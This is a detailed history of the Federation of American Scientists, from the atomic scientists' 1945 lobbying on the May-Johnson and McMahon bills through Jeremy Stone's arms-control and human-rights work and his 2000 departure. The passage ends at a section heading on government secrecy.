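# The Federation of American Scientists, from its founding in 1945 to emerging-technology policy

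## How atomic scientists founded the Federation and lobbied Congress, 1945 to 1946

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit policy organisation based in Washington, D.C. Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded it in late 1945 because they wanted a say in how governments would control the weapon. It has since lobbied Congress, developed arms-control proposals and published information that governments keep secret. Since about 2018 it has also helped outside experts write policy proposals, some on artificial intelligence.

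The founders came from the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Research began at universities, but the plants required industrial-scale construction. According to EBSCO, the Army took control in 1942, with General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in command. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the theoretical work, Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and built the bombs.

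The Army kept each group of workers at Chicago and Oak Ridge ignorant of what the others were doing, but at Los Alamos the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists with clearance could discuss their findings with one another. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis, traces much of the later disagreement among the scientists to this difference in secrecy. The thesis relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history, *A Peril and a Hope*.

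### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first to try. In 1944 he met President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill separately and urged them to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb before it existed. He argued in a memorandum that secret competition would permanently threaten everyone, and that preventing it would require openness about industry and military preparations, which no country would accept without a guarantee of common security in return. Churchill was furious and remarked that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). That September he and Roosevelt signed a note that dismissed the proposal and allowed for the bomb's use against Japan.

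In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck made a similar case in what became known as the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the magazine he later helped found. His co-authors included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The report argued that the only real secret of the bomb was that it worked. Dropping one would reveal that secret, and doing so without an international agreement would mean "a flying start" to an unlimited arms race. The report therefore opposed bombing Japanese cities. It recommended a public demonstration only if the prospects for international control looked good. Otherwise, it said, the United States should consider keeping the bomb hidden, so that other governments would have to rely on guesswork when deciding whether to race.

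The report had little effect. A panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, already advised the government. They ran laboratories and had worked closely with officials throughout the war, so the Chicago scientists who wrote the report doubted that any of them would dissent.

### The site associations and their three claims

William Higinbotham, a physicist and the first chairman of FAS, designed the circuit that sent out the final second of signals at the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. He watched the explosion from 18 miles away and did not sleep that night. *Who was Willy Higinbotham?*, a collection of his letters and memoirs edited by his daughter (Schletter, 2015), is the most useful first-hand source on how the organising began, though he wrote much of it decades later.

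After Japan surrendered, Groves said that the Soviets would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and congressmen began to talk about defences against it. Scientists at Los Alamos thought both ideas were wrong, and some of them began meeting in Higinbotham's office in the evenings. About sixty people came to the first large meeting, on 20 August. They agreed to form an organisation but disagreed on its scope, since some wanted it to look after scientists' welfare as well. On 23 August a committee of nine sent out an invitation to a meeting on 30 August, which about five hundred scientists and engineers attended. They voted overwhelmingly to create the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. In their founding motion, they stated that scientists' special knowledge gives them "special social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens".

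The scientists elected Higinbotham chairman, which surprised him. He thought they chose him because he had no Nobel Prize and, unlike Szilard, no strong beliefs, and because he was good at finding positions people could unite around.

Scientists at other sites were organising at the same time. Scientific staff at Chicago founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on 26 September and adopted a constitution on 30 October, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*. About 200 people joined, some 90 per cent of the laboratory's scientists. Oak Ridge had its own association. All of the groups stayed quiet in public through September because the War Department had asked them to.

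Three claims united the groups. The first was that there was no secret, because now that everyone knew a bomb was possible, scientists anywhere could work out how to make one. The second was that there was no defence. Higinbotham had reasoned after the test that the best air defences in Europe had shot down about ten per cent of attacking bombers, and that the other ninety per cent would destroy the cities if they carried atomic bombs. The third was that the world therefore needed international control, meaning an international authority over dangerous atomic work.

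In Schletter's account, Edward Teller was the only Los Alamos scientist who refused to endorse the third conclusion, which he said was political, not technical. Higinbotham later heard that Szilard had replied that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are.

That reply does not quite meet the objection. The physicists knew more than anyone about the danger of the bomb, but their training did not equip them to judge whether Stalin or the US Senate would accept an international authority. Part of the third claim was technical, however. The Los Alamos group also asserted that control of the bomb was scientifically feasible and need not interfere with peaceful research. They did have special knowledge on that question, so Teller's complaint applies only to the rest of the claim.

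### When the Federation began, and why it changed its name

Sources disagree about the founding date. Drueding writes that men and women from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington by 31 October 1945 to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives only November. Some reference works give 30 November, which cannot be right, because a New Zealand newspaper, the Wanganui Chronicle, had already printed the new body's aims on 10 November in *Atomic Power* (1945). Delegates probably founded it at a meeting that began around 31 October.

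The new name, Federation of American Scientists, is usually dated to 6 January 1946. FAS treats this as a change of name, but archivists are less sure. SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists*, an archival record, describes a federation of seven associations "organized in 1946", and the American Institute of Physics' *University of Chicago collection of atomic scientists' printed and near-print material, 1945-1952* lists the two federations as separate groups. According to Drueding, the Federation of Atomic Scientists was still sending a witness to the Senate on 28 January. It seems reasonable to date FAS from 1945 because the people, the office and the campaign carried over, although the membership changed.

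The federation replaced "Atomic" with "American" in its name to include scientists who had not worked on the bomb. The Chicago association had admitted only people who had done scientific work for the Manhattan Project, but the wider federation took in groups with no such rule, including one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946* notes that the Cambridge group's members came mainly from the staffs of Harvard and MIT. A Washington association formed in the same month that the federation changed its name. FAS could now speak for scientists in general, although its authority with the public still rested on the minority who had built the bomb.

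The Federation had one modest office and one secretary. Of the twenty-three delegates in Washington in November 1945, only six were thirty-five or older. Higinbotham had offered to manage the office for a year, and in January the delegates elected him chairman.

### The May-Johnson bill

By then the scientists had fought their first campaign. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, written for the War Department, on who should run domestic atomic energy. President Truman sent Congress a message of support the same day.

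The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. Military officers could have held those two jobs, but the bill did not require it. The commission would have had custody of all atomic-energy ores, plants, technical information and patents, and power over research of any scale that involved splitting or transmuting atoms. It could have declared any information secret at the source. According to Drueding, breaking a security rule would have carried a fine of up to $100,000 and up to ten years in prison. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the maximum prison term as five years. Passing on information with intent to harm the country would have carried a fine of up to $300,000 and up to thirty years in prison.

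The bill's penalties alarmed the scientists, but its omissions bothered them more. It made no provision for a future international agreement and barely mentioned peaceful uses of atomic energy. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said a scientist abroad would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The scientists also argued that if the commission could classify its own decisions, voters would have no means of judging them.

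May held a single day of hearings on the bill, on 9 October, and Groves was among those who testified for it. That evening the Chicago association met to go through copies of the bill that Szilard had brought back. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release that called the bill the result of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton, the fourth member of the panel, did not sign.

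Much of the rank and file broke with the panel over this. They had assumed that it was representing them while the bill took shape. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in the four leaders was shaken and that he believed they "were duped". According to a rumour that nobody has substantiated, Groves had briefed the panel orally and left out the possibility of military control. Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything" under it, and that a wise commission would have nearly complete freedom.

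Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where secrecy had been strictest, were the most hostile to the bill. Those at Los Alamos held back for a while because they trusted Oppenheimer when he told them that he was working to improve it and that open opposition would do harm.

From 15 October several of the scientists worked out of a Washington hotel, where they visited congressmen, gave interviews and recruited allies. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Farm Bureau endorsed civilian control. May relented and allowed a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson attacked the bill. Compton criticised its security provisions. Oppenheimer again asked Congress to pass it quickly, with an amendment to protect research.

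Time reported in *The Atomic Age* that the House Military Affairs Committee was "flooded with scientists' protests" as it began to overhaul the bill. The committee softened the secrecy provisions in the last week of October, but opposition continued. Truman's adviser John Snyder sent him a list of the bill's faults. The administration began to withdraw its support in early November, and by December the bill was dead in the Senate.

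### Whether scientists should speak on politics

Compton disliked much of the bill but also objected to how his younger colleagues were fighting it. He said that scientists who commented on its political or administrative side should make clear that they did so "in their capacity as citizens". He complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused the issue by taking their views to Congress.

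Rabinowitch and two Chicago colleagues, Hill and Simpson, set out the movement's position in *Life* magazine on 29 October. They wrote that scientists had helped mankind to take the first step into a new world and so had "the responsibility of warning and advising" it. The Los Alamos motion in August had contained much the same argument. On this view, physicists had a responsibility to advise on what to do about the bomb as well as to describe its effects.

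Some of the bill's supporters did follow Compton's rule. Two hundred people from Caltech and other Californian institutions wrote to Congress in favour of the bill and identified themselves as "private citizens". Oppenheimer was one of them, but the label meant little in his case because no congressman would have seen him as an ordinary citizen.

Smith thought Compton's line was hard to draw, but she also thought that having no line was a problem, because the public might lose respect for science if "scientific facts" led scientists to opposite conclusions. Scientists were already reaching opposite conclusions in October 1945, when three of the country's best-known physicists endorsed a bill that hundreds of their colleagues said would wreck their field. No measurement could settle who was right, and this is the strongest evidence for Compton's position. But in practice his rule would have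 bound only scientists who were not already advising the government. The four panel members had been giving the government political advice about the bomb for months, and Drueding finds no sign that they thought they were breaking any rule.

### Physics for senators, and the McMahon bill

The Senate had meanwhile set up its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy under Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut. The physicist Edward Condon, an ally of the movement, advised it. From late November the committee heard mostly from scientists, who taught its members basic atomic physics in a programme known as "physics for senators". The scientists hoped that politicians who understood this much would be competent to make nuclear policy.

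The lessons helped win the committee's time and goodwill but did not persuade it of the first of the three claims. Time reported in *The Congress* that, after five months of argument, the senators agreed only that the United States should keep the secret, even though the scientists insisted there was none. The senators were still divided over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

McMahon's bill, ready by early January 1946, met nearly every objection to May-Johnson. It proposed a full-time civilian commission, answerable to the president, as the only producer and distributor of the fissionable material used in bombs and reactors. The commission would publish information as well as control it, and report every quarter. Penalties would not exceed those of the Espionage Act. Any later international agreement would override the law.

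The first weeks went well for the Federation. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, complained that the bill provided no formal link to the armed forces. The biochemist Harrison Davies, the Federation's witness, replied on 28 January that military control ran against American tradition and that the subject was too important to foreign policy for soldiers to govern. He claimed the support of more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers. On 31 January Truman wrote to McMahon in favour of a civilian commission.

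On 16 February, news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring and arrested twenty-two people on charges of passing it information, some of it about the bomb. Groves said more had leaked in four weeks than in the whole war, and blamed Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists." Letters to Congress in support of the bill fell to a trickle.

On 12 March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board, which the commission would have to consult on anything the board judged relevant to defence. The board would also have the right to look into "all matters before the Commission". A week later Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, travelled to Washington and won over General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, who was keen to limit the military's role. With Eisenhower's backing, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment to confine the board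 to military applications and make it responsible to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. The scientists' associations did not fight the deal, though none formally approved it and some members thought Hogness could have got more.

They had less success on secrecy. In April the Senate committee renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and reversed its default, so that atomic information would be restricted until the commission released it. The committee also doubled the penalties. FAS leaders set aside their objections and pushed for quick passage, and the Senate approved the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

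The bill met more resistance in the House. Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall it with allegations of subversion at Oak Ridge, and other members made similar attacks on the scientists during the debate. The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. By then it carried seventy-one amendments, so the wide margin is a poor measure of support for what the scientists wanted. FAS and its allies had spent weeks urging people to demand the Senate's version, and they then telegraphed, telephoned and visited members of the joint committee that had to reconcile the two texts. Both houses approved the result on 26 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946.

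The scientists got a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, with the military confined to a liaison committee. The joint committee had also removed the House's provisions for military participation. But the scientists lost on secrecy, as the Act included a death penalty for deliberate leaks and gave the FBI broad powers. The museum's historian writes that Congress relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge, but that is hard to reconcile with the text Drueding describes. The Act's maximum penalty was harsher than that of the May-Johnson bill, whose thirty-year prison term had helped start the scientists' campaign.

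### How much of the Act was the Federation's doing

FAS's own history calls the organisation "instrumental" in the passage of the McMahon Act, and outside accounts also give the scientists a good deal of credit. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which draws on Smith and on the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, says the movement particularly championed the argument that defeated May-Johnson, and that McMahon's first draft reflected the scientists' views. In 1948, a legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum called them "a major political factor" in the legislation.

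The site associations did the early damage to the May-Johnson bill. May reopened his hearings on 18 October and his committee was rewriting the bill within days, but the Federation was founded only at the end of the month. The associations and the Federation were largely the same people, so the distinction affects the wording of the claim more than its substance. The War Department had also weakened its own bill by not showing the text to the Bureau of the Budget or other departments first, and a one-day hearing on such a subject offended people who had no view on physics.

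The case that FAS was instrumental is stronger for the McMahon Act, though uneven. FAS testified, kept the letters coming and lobbied the joint committee that removed the House's military provisions. Nobody can say how the committee's members would have acted without the telegrams. One chemist and a sympathetic general achieved the most important single rescue, the rewriting of Vandenberg's amendment, without formal approval from any of the associations. "Instrumental" fairly describes the role of the movement as a whole in securing civilian control, but not its effect on the secrecy provisions, which Congress tightened over the scientists' protests.

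The Act left room for international control, the aim that had first brought most of the members into politics. But Congress could not make an international agreement on its own, and the scientists had no method ready for lobbying foreign governments.

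## Arms control from the 1946 United Nations talks to Jeremy Stone

Scientists in the movement did some of the groundwork for the American plan for international control, though FAS did not write it. In November 1945 a group of them in Washington began to study whether inspectors could detect weapons production at each stage. The War Department took over the studies in January and gave them to a committee under Manson Benedict, an enrichment specialist from Oak Ridge. Its members included Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist. According to Drueding, the scientists were happy to leave the work to the committee because they trusted its members and were busy with Congress.

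The State Department set up its own committee that month under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the drafting. Oppenheimer, the board's chief scientist, spent the first two days teaching the others nuclear physics.

### An international owner for uranium

Most steps towards a power reactor are also steps towards a bomb. A government with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could therefore get close to a weapon without breaking any promise, and an inspector would have to guess at its intentions. The board proposed taking those activities away from governments. Under its plan, set out in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), published on 28 March, an Atomic Development Authority would control raw materials, run the production plants and do all research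 on explosives. Nations would keep other research and the safer kinds of reactor, under licence. Inspectors would look mainly for illicit mining, and any mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The board also hoped to make more activities safe by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in an isotope, a chemically identical form of the element, that would spoil the material for bombs but leave it usable for power. Some members of the public thought this was a complete safeguard, so Groves gathered twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct them. In a statement that the State Department released on 9 April, the scientists explained that separating the isotopes again would require a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably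 take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only months, and some denatured material could still make a much weaker weapon. Denaturing could delay bomb-making, but only if inspectors could be fairly sure that no hidden separation plant existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to stay on under him. Baruch kept most of their plan but added penalties. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, the board had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. On 14 June 1946 Baruch called for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators that no Security Council member could veto.

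Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban the weapons first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months and a system of control set up afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch wanted the authority in place before the United States destroyed its bombs, which would have opened Soviet territory to the authority while the Americans still had theirs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviets.

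The talks produced one result in the scientists' favour. In October the commission's technical committee found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically impossible, which is roughly what the Los Alamos group had claimed a year earlier. The Soviet member called the finding hypothetical because the information behind it was incomplete. A 1972 study for the U.S. Congress describes what followed. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission declared an impasse in 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949.

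A better plan probably would not have succeeded. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection, but he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Baruch's penalties probably made the plan easier to refuse without being the reason for the refusal.

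The Non-Proliferation Treaty later adopted inspection without international ownership. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors and admit inspectors. In the IAEA Bulletin in 1986, a former scientific adviser to the French delegation pointed out that a 1947 Soviet proposal rejected by the commission closely resembled the treaty.

### The radio campaign

While the diplomats argued, FAS tried to win over the American public. In a poll of October 1945, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the UN Security Council. On 14 February 1946 Higinbotham wrote to the War Advertising Council, the industry body that had run wartime public-service campaigns, and asked it to present the "basic facts" that led to international control. As a result, from late summer, announcers and hosts read messages about atomic energy on popular programmes,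 including Bob Hope's (Melillo 2023, *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*). In one message, listeners heard that ignorance was a keg of dynamite "and you're sitting on it".

Melillo blames the failure on giving listeners nothing concrete to do. The announcers told them to read newspapers and form discussion groups. FAS's campaign for the McMahon bill had been much more specific, since supporters could telegraph a congressman about a named bill. The scientists also disagreed among themselves about the message. Albert Einstein lent his name to a $1 million appeal, but the scientists never raised enough for the pamphlet meant to follow the frightening broadcasts with information.

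The historian Megan Barnhart Sethi's 2009 chapter on the campaign has a subtitle ending in "the Problem of the Public". FAS wanted its audience "armed with the facts" and free of emotion and prejudice, because it assumed that people who had the facts would reach the scientists' conclusion. Its dealings with public relations firms mostly fell through because FAS and the firms could not agree on how to address people who knew nothing about the subject. One scientist, still assuming that understanding would lead to agreement, concluded that the scientists had failed, since American foreign policy would be different if the public had understood them.

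Melillo argues that the campaign was the scientists' best hope of getting Truman to negotiate further, and that its failure helped make the arms race possible. That seems too strong, because even a better campaign that persuaded Truman could not have influenced Stalin.

### Fewer members and smaller proposals

The Federation of American Scientists puts its membership at nearly 2,500 in 1948. By then anti-communism was damaging the movement. In the summer of 1946 its education committee had dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher, and FBI documents indicate that the aim was to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947 politically active scientists had trouble getting the security clearances they needed for work. The House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee, for years without finding him guilty of anything. Drueding describes memos instructing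 members to label political opinions and keep them separate from scientific facts, much as Compton had urged them to do in 1945. By 1950 financial and political trouble had nearly ended the movement.

FAS survived as a group of volunteers. Its agenda for 1953 still included international control, but much of the rest was about passports, loyalty investigations and freedom of research. Alice Kimball Smith thought that by defending scientists in those years, FAS had helped civil liberties generally. Scientists could now also find influence inside government. The organisation had about thirty chapters in the 1950s and two by 1970, according to Adam Briggle's encyclopedia article on FAS, which draws on Jeremy Stone's memoir. Its budget in 1969 was roughly $7,000.

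Its arms-control proposals also became more modest. In 1949, as the UN talks were failing, an FAS newsletter published a set of points under which UN ownership was no longer essential, provided inspection was adequate. Under these points, the dispute over the veto did not matter either, because inspectors would have given their warning before any violation came to a vote in the Security Council.

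In the 1950s FAS took up nuclear testing. Several members of its Cambridge branch assembled the evidence on the genetic effects of fallout and presented a report in February 1956, and FAS then made them a national committee on radiation hazards (Federation of American Scientists, 1956). On 12 June 1957 FAS again urged an international ban on tests of large weapons (Federation of American Scientists, 1957). Its executive committee argued that monitors outside a country's borders could detect any explosion above 100 kilotons, and perhaps much smaller ones, so neither side would have to admit inspectors. FAS saw the ban as a first step that could set a precedent and give a UN agency practice in inspection.

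The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground in 1963. Smith credits the scientists' movement with a part in that treaty, but she includes all the groups that grew out of the movement, among them the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. She does not single out FAS.

### Stone's argument against missile defence

Before he worked for FAS, Jeremy Stone came up with the idea that contributed most to its later reputation. Stone, the son of the radical journalist I. F. Stone, was a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, a think tank run by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. One of his first tasks was to study the evacuation of American cities in a nuclear crisis. When the officials who had paid for the study asked whether the plan would work, he told them it would not.

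In 1963 Jeremy Stone had what he called "an electric thought". If the Soviet Union could be persuaded not to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a defence against incoming nuclear missiles, perhaps the United States would not build one either. He wrote in his memoir *Every Man Should Try* (1999) that both countries would avoid wasting money on ineffective systems that would also increase each side's interest in "offsetting offensive missile systems" (quoted by Sandomir in *Peace advocate Jeremy Stone '57 dies at his home*).

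Suppose a country believes that it must be able to land 100 warheads on its enemy to deter an attack. With no defence, it needs 100. If the enemy builds a defence that stops half of them, it needs 200, and if the defence stops three-quarters, it needs 400. In general, it must divide the number it wants to land by the share that gets through. If the country plans for a defence that stops half, but the real system stops only a fifth, 160 of its 200 warheads would land, and the defender would be worse off than if it had built no defence.

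Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also warned in a 1968 essay that a much stronger side with a good defence might be tempted to strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and count on its defence to stop the rest. He thought the two superpowers were too evenly matched for this to be a real option.

John Lehman, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, rejected the premise that an opponent will respond to missile defences by building more missiles, saying in 1985 that the idea "doesn't make common sense". FAS asked in reply why the United States was then fully prepared to do the same in response to Soviet defences. Lehman's objection still has some force, because a poor country might give up, and the argument depends on missiles being cheaper than defences.

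### Lobbying Moscow

Most of the detail about Stone's travels comes from his own entertaining but immodest account in *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, an interview published by Spencer (1995). In about 1964 he presented his paper to a private meeting of American and Soviet experts organised by Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist and former FAS chairman. The Americans liked the paper, but the Soviets denounced it, and a Soviet general complained of an ultimatum and threatened to walk out.

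Stone then went to the Soviet Union every year from 1966 to 1970 at his own expense. His wife, B. J. Stone, also a mathematician, learned Russian for the trips. He lectured, met editors and officials, and paid to have one of his papers translated and delivered to influential people. Sometimes well-dressed strangers who would not give their names came to his lectures. When they asked why the Americans could build a better defence, he told them that Americans were richer and did not worry about the money. Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist who had advised Stalin, took up Stone's case in the Soviet press but changed the argument, telling readers that American capitalists wanted missile defences because they would profit from them.

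The best independent evidence that Stone's efforts mattered comes from Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. He told Sandomir that by 1966 some Soviet military scientists close to Prime Minister Kosygin were calling an American plan to limit missile defences "Jeremy Stone's proposal". "He changed a lot of minds," Evangelista said. The name is good evidence that the idea had reached influential people and that they connected it with Stone, but it does not prove that he changed policy. The written record is also thin. In 1994, while working on the subject, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

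Joseph Rotblat, who led Pugwash, thought its meetings had changed the minds of the leading Soviet scientists. Stone replied that knowing when they changed their minds did not show that Pugwash was the cause, an objection that applies equally to his own visits. He also believed that the scientists had understood the argument from the start and said so only once it was safe. If he was right, the decisive change was a political one inside the Soviet government. By then Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, was pressing Kosygin on the same point.

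The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It limited the number, type and placement of missile defences, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The historian Metta Spencer has written that the treaty was signed "probably in part because of" Stone's "freelance diplomacy". The credit for this work belongs to Stone rather than FAS, because he had stopped working on the subject when official talks began and took over FAS only in 1970. FAS's *Federation Celebrates Its 50th Anniversary!* (1995) nevertheless lists the work among the organisation's achievements since 1970.

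### One employee and a newsletter

Stone was FAS's first full-time employee in more than twenty years, and for about five years he was its only one. He dissolved the chapter system, and the two remaining chapters, one of them the Union of Concerned Scientists in Boston, became independent. FAS was then a federation in name only, but its single office could take a position without consulting anyone.

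Stone's main tool was a monthly newsletter, an approach he borrowed from his father. He studied a subject in depth and wrote a pointed editorial on it. He also testified to Congress and wrote for newspapers. The federation's membership rose by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974. As many as 57 Nobel laureates were sponsors, according to Valley News. Morton Halperin, a former government official, thought Stone understood that governments respond to "an idea for what they can actually do" and not to lectures about peace.

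In 1972, soon after President Nixon's visit to China, Stone led a scientific delegation there and arranged a return visit over dinner with Premier Zhou Enlai. FAS describes this as the first scientific exchange between the United States and China in the Communist period.

Stone's human-rights work shows more clearly what FAS enabled him to do that he could not have done alone. In 1975 he went to Moscow to see whether Soviet scientists were getting the rights promised in the Helsinki Accords, an East-West agreement signed that summer. He met dissidents, including Sakharov, and on his return wrote a newsletter criticising the president of the US National Academy of Sciences for failing to help them while in Moscow. Stone sent it to the academy's roughly one thousand members, and 250 wrote back to support a change of position. FAS then wrote to 125,000 scientists and asked them to press their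 professional societies for human-rights committees. By Stone's account, all the major societies set one up, whereas only the physicists had one before.

Stone's effect on Sakharov's own case is harder to judge. In 1975 FAS boycotted a scientific meeting in Moscow until Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, got a visa for eye treatment abroad. The visa came on the last day of the meeting. When Stone claimed some credit, Sakharov pointed out that the King of Belgium and Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, had both raised the case with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. After the Soviet authorities exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, FAS asked to visit him, was refused, and broke off all dealings with the Soviet Union for three years, a serious sacrifice for an arms-control group. Stone also publicised Sakharov's hunger strikes, and Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev,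 and nuclear reductions* names him among the foreign supporters who kept attention on the case until Sakharov's release in 1986.

### Star Wars and the specialists

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, widely known as Star Wars, a programme to defend the United States against missiles. It threatened the ABM Treaty, and Stone resumed talks with the Soviets on the understanding that he would bring up Sakharov at every meeting.

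The Soviet government refused to cut its offensive missiles while Reagan pursued defences, but Stone thought cuts could discourage him from building them. He had earlier proposed that the two sides shrink every limit in SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range weapons, by a fixed percentage each year. President Carter had offered Brezhnev 5 per cent a year for five years, which would have cut the limits by about a quarter. In April 1985 Stone told about forty people in Moscow that the Soviets should link such cuts to the ABM Treaty. They should stop objecting to talk of Star Wars and begin yearly cuts, but make clear that the cuts would end if the United States broke the treaty. Each year of reductions would then give the United States more to lose by breaking it. He called this the "bear hug". Georgy Arbatov, the Soviet government's leading expert on America, told him there would be "blood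 all over the floor" if anyone proposed it.

In September 1989 the Soviets dropped their demand for assurances about Star Wars and reserved the right to abandon a strategic arms treaty if the Americans broke the ABM Treaty. Stone called it "exactly my version" and "a complete success for me". The Soviet position closely matched his, but Sakharov had pressed a similar idea from inside the country, and the physicist Sidney Drell credited him with it. Sakharov's version differed in that he would have halted the cuts only if the Americans deployed a system. The Soviets also heard other arguments in the four years between the lecture and their decision. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds from Soviet documents that Reagan's programme was not decisive in advancing the arms talks. This is evidence against the view that the programme forced Soviet concessions, but it does not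 show who persuaded Moscow to change its position.

By this time Stone had a staff. He hired young people without obvious credentials and gave them large problems to work on. John Pike, who lectured alongside him in Moscow, became one of the best-known critics of Star Wars. David Albright spent seven years at FAS working on nuclear weapons production and proliferation, including the Brazilian and Argentine programmes, before founding his own institute. Steven Aftergood, who joined in 1989, worked on government secrecy.

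FAS also did technical work with Soviet scientists. The American Physical Society (1996) describes a joint study that found the radiation from a nuclear warhead was detectable. The finding mattered because American officials said nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile on a ship from a conventional one. The Soviets later lent a real warhead for a demonstration, though it was another American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, that took part.

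In 1988 the physicist Joel Primack led an FAS campaign to end the Soviet use of nuclear reactors to power satellites. One such satellite had scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union launched its last reactor-powered radar satellite in March 1988, so the campaign may have reinforced a decision that others had already made.

### The Morrison accusation

Stone called FAS an "idea factory", but the ideas "were almost always his own", according to Valley News. Pike thought this was an advantage because Stone could work on whatever interested him, without the constraints of a large institution. Charles Ferguson, a later president, doubted that FAS would have survived without Stone. Even in a 1995 newsletter, when it had a staff of about a dozen, FAS listed most of its achievements under the names of individuals. In the same issue, FAS warned that several project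 directors were reaching the end of their funding, and a project built around one person is hard to continue after that person leaves.

Working this way also left few people to stop Stone when he was wrong. In his 1999 memoir he suggested that a Manhattan Project scientist he called "X" had spied for the Soviet Union, and then confirmed to a New York Times reporter that he meant Philip Morrison. Morrison was a founder and former chairman of FAS, and a friend of Stone's. Stone had not shown the chapter to the people who endorsed the book.

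The Nation's *Of Scientists and Spies* describes how weak Stone's case against Morrison was. Stone relied on KGB accounts of an agent known as "Perseus", who may never have existed, and thought he recognised Morrison in a fairly ordinary remark attributed to the agent. But the key document described Perseus as a Spanish Civil War veteran whose parents were from New York. Morrison's parents had never lived there, and he could hardly have fought in Spain because he had had polio. Five years earlier, Stone had helped defend Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bohr against a similar accusation from a former KGB officer.

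Morrison denied the charge, and Stone grudgingly accepted the denial. In November 1999, Stone brought a lawyer to a meeting of FAS's executive committee and repeated the charge. "I don't believe my own retraction," he said, according to a witness. His departure was already public, and FAS's chairman, Carl Kaysen, maintained that Stone had simply decided to retire, as he had been saying he would for five years. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked with FAS since the early 1970s, told The Nation that if Stone made the charge again, people would be relieved if he did it after leaving. Stone left in 2000. In an obituary of Stone for FAS, Aftergood wrote that his intuitions sometimes "hardened prematurely into convictions", and that Morrison had forgiven him.

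## Challenging government secrecy and publishing nuclear information

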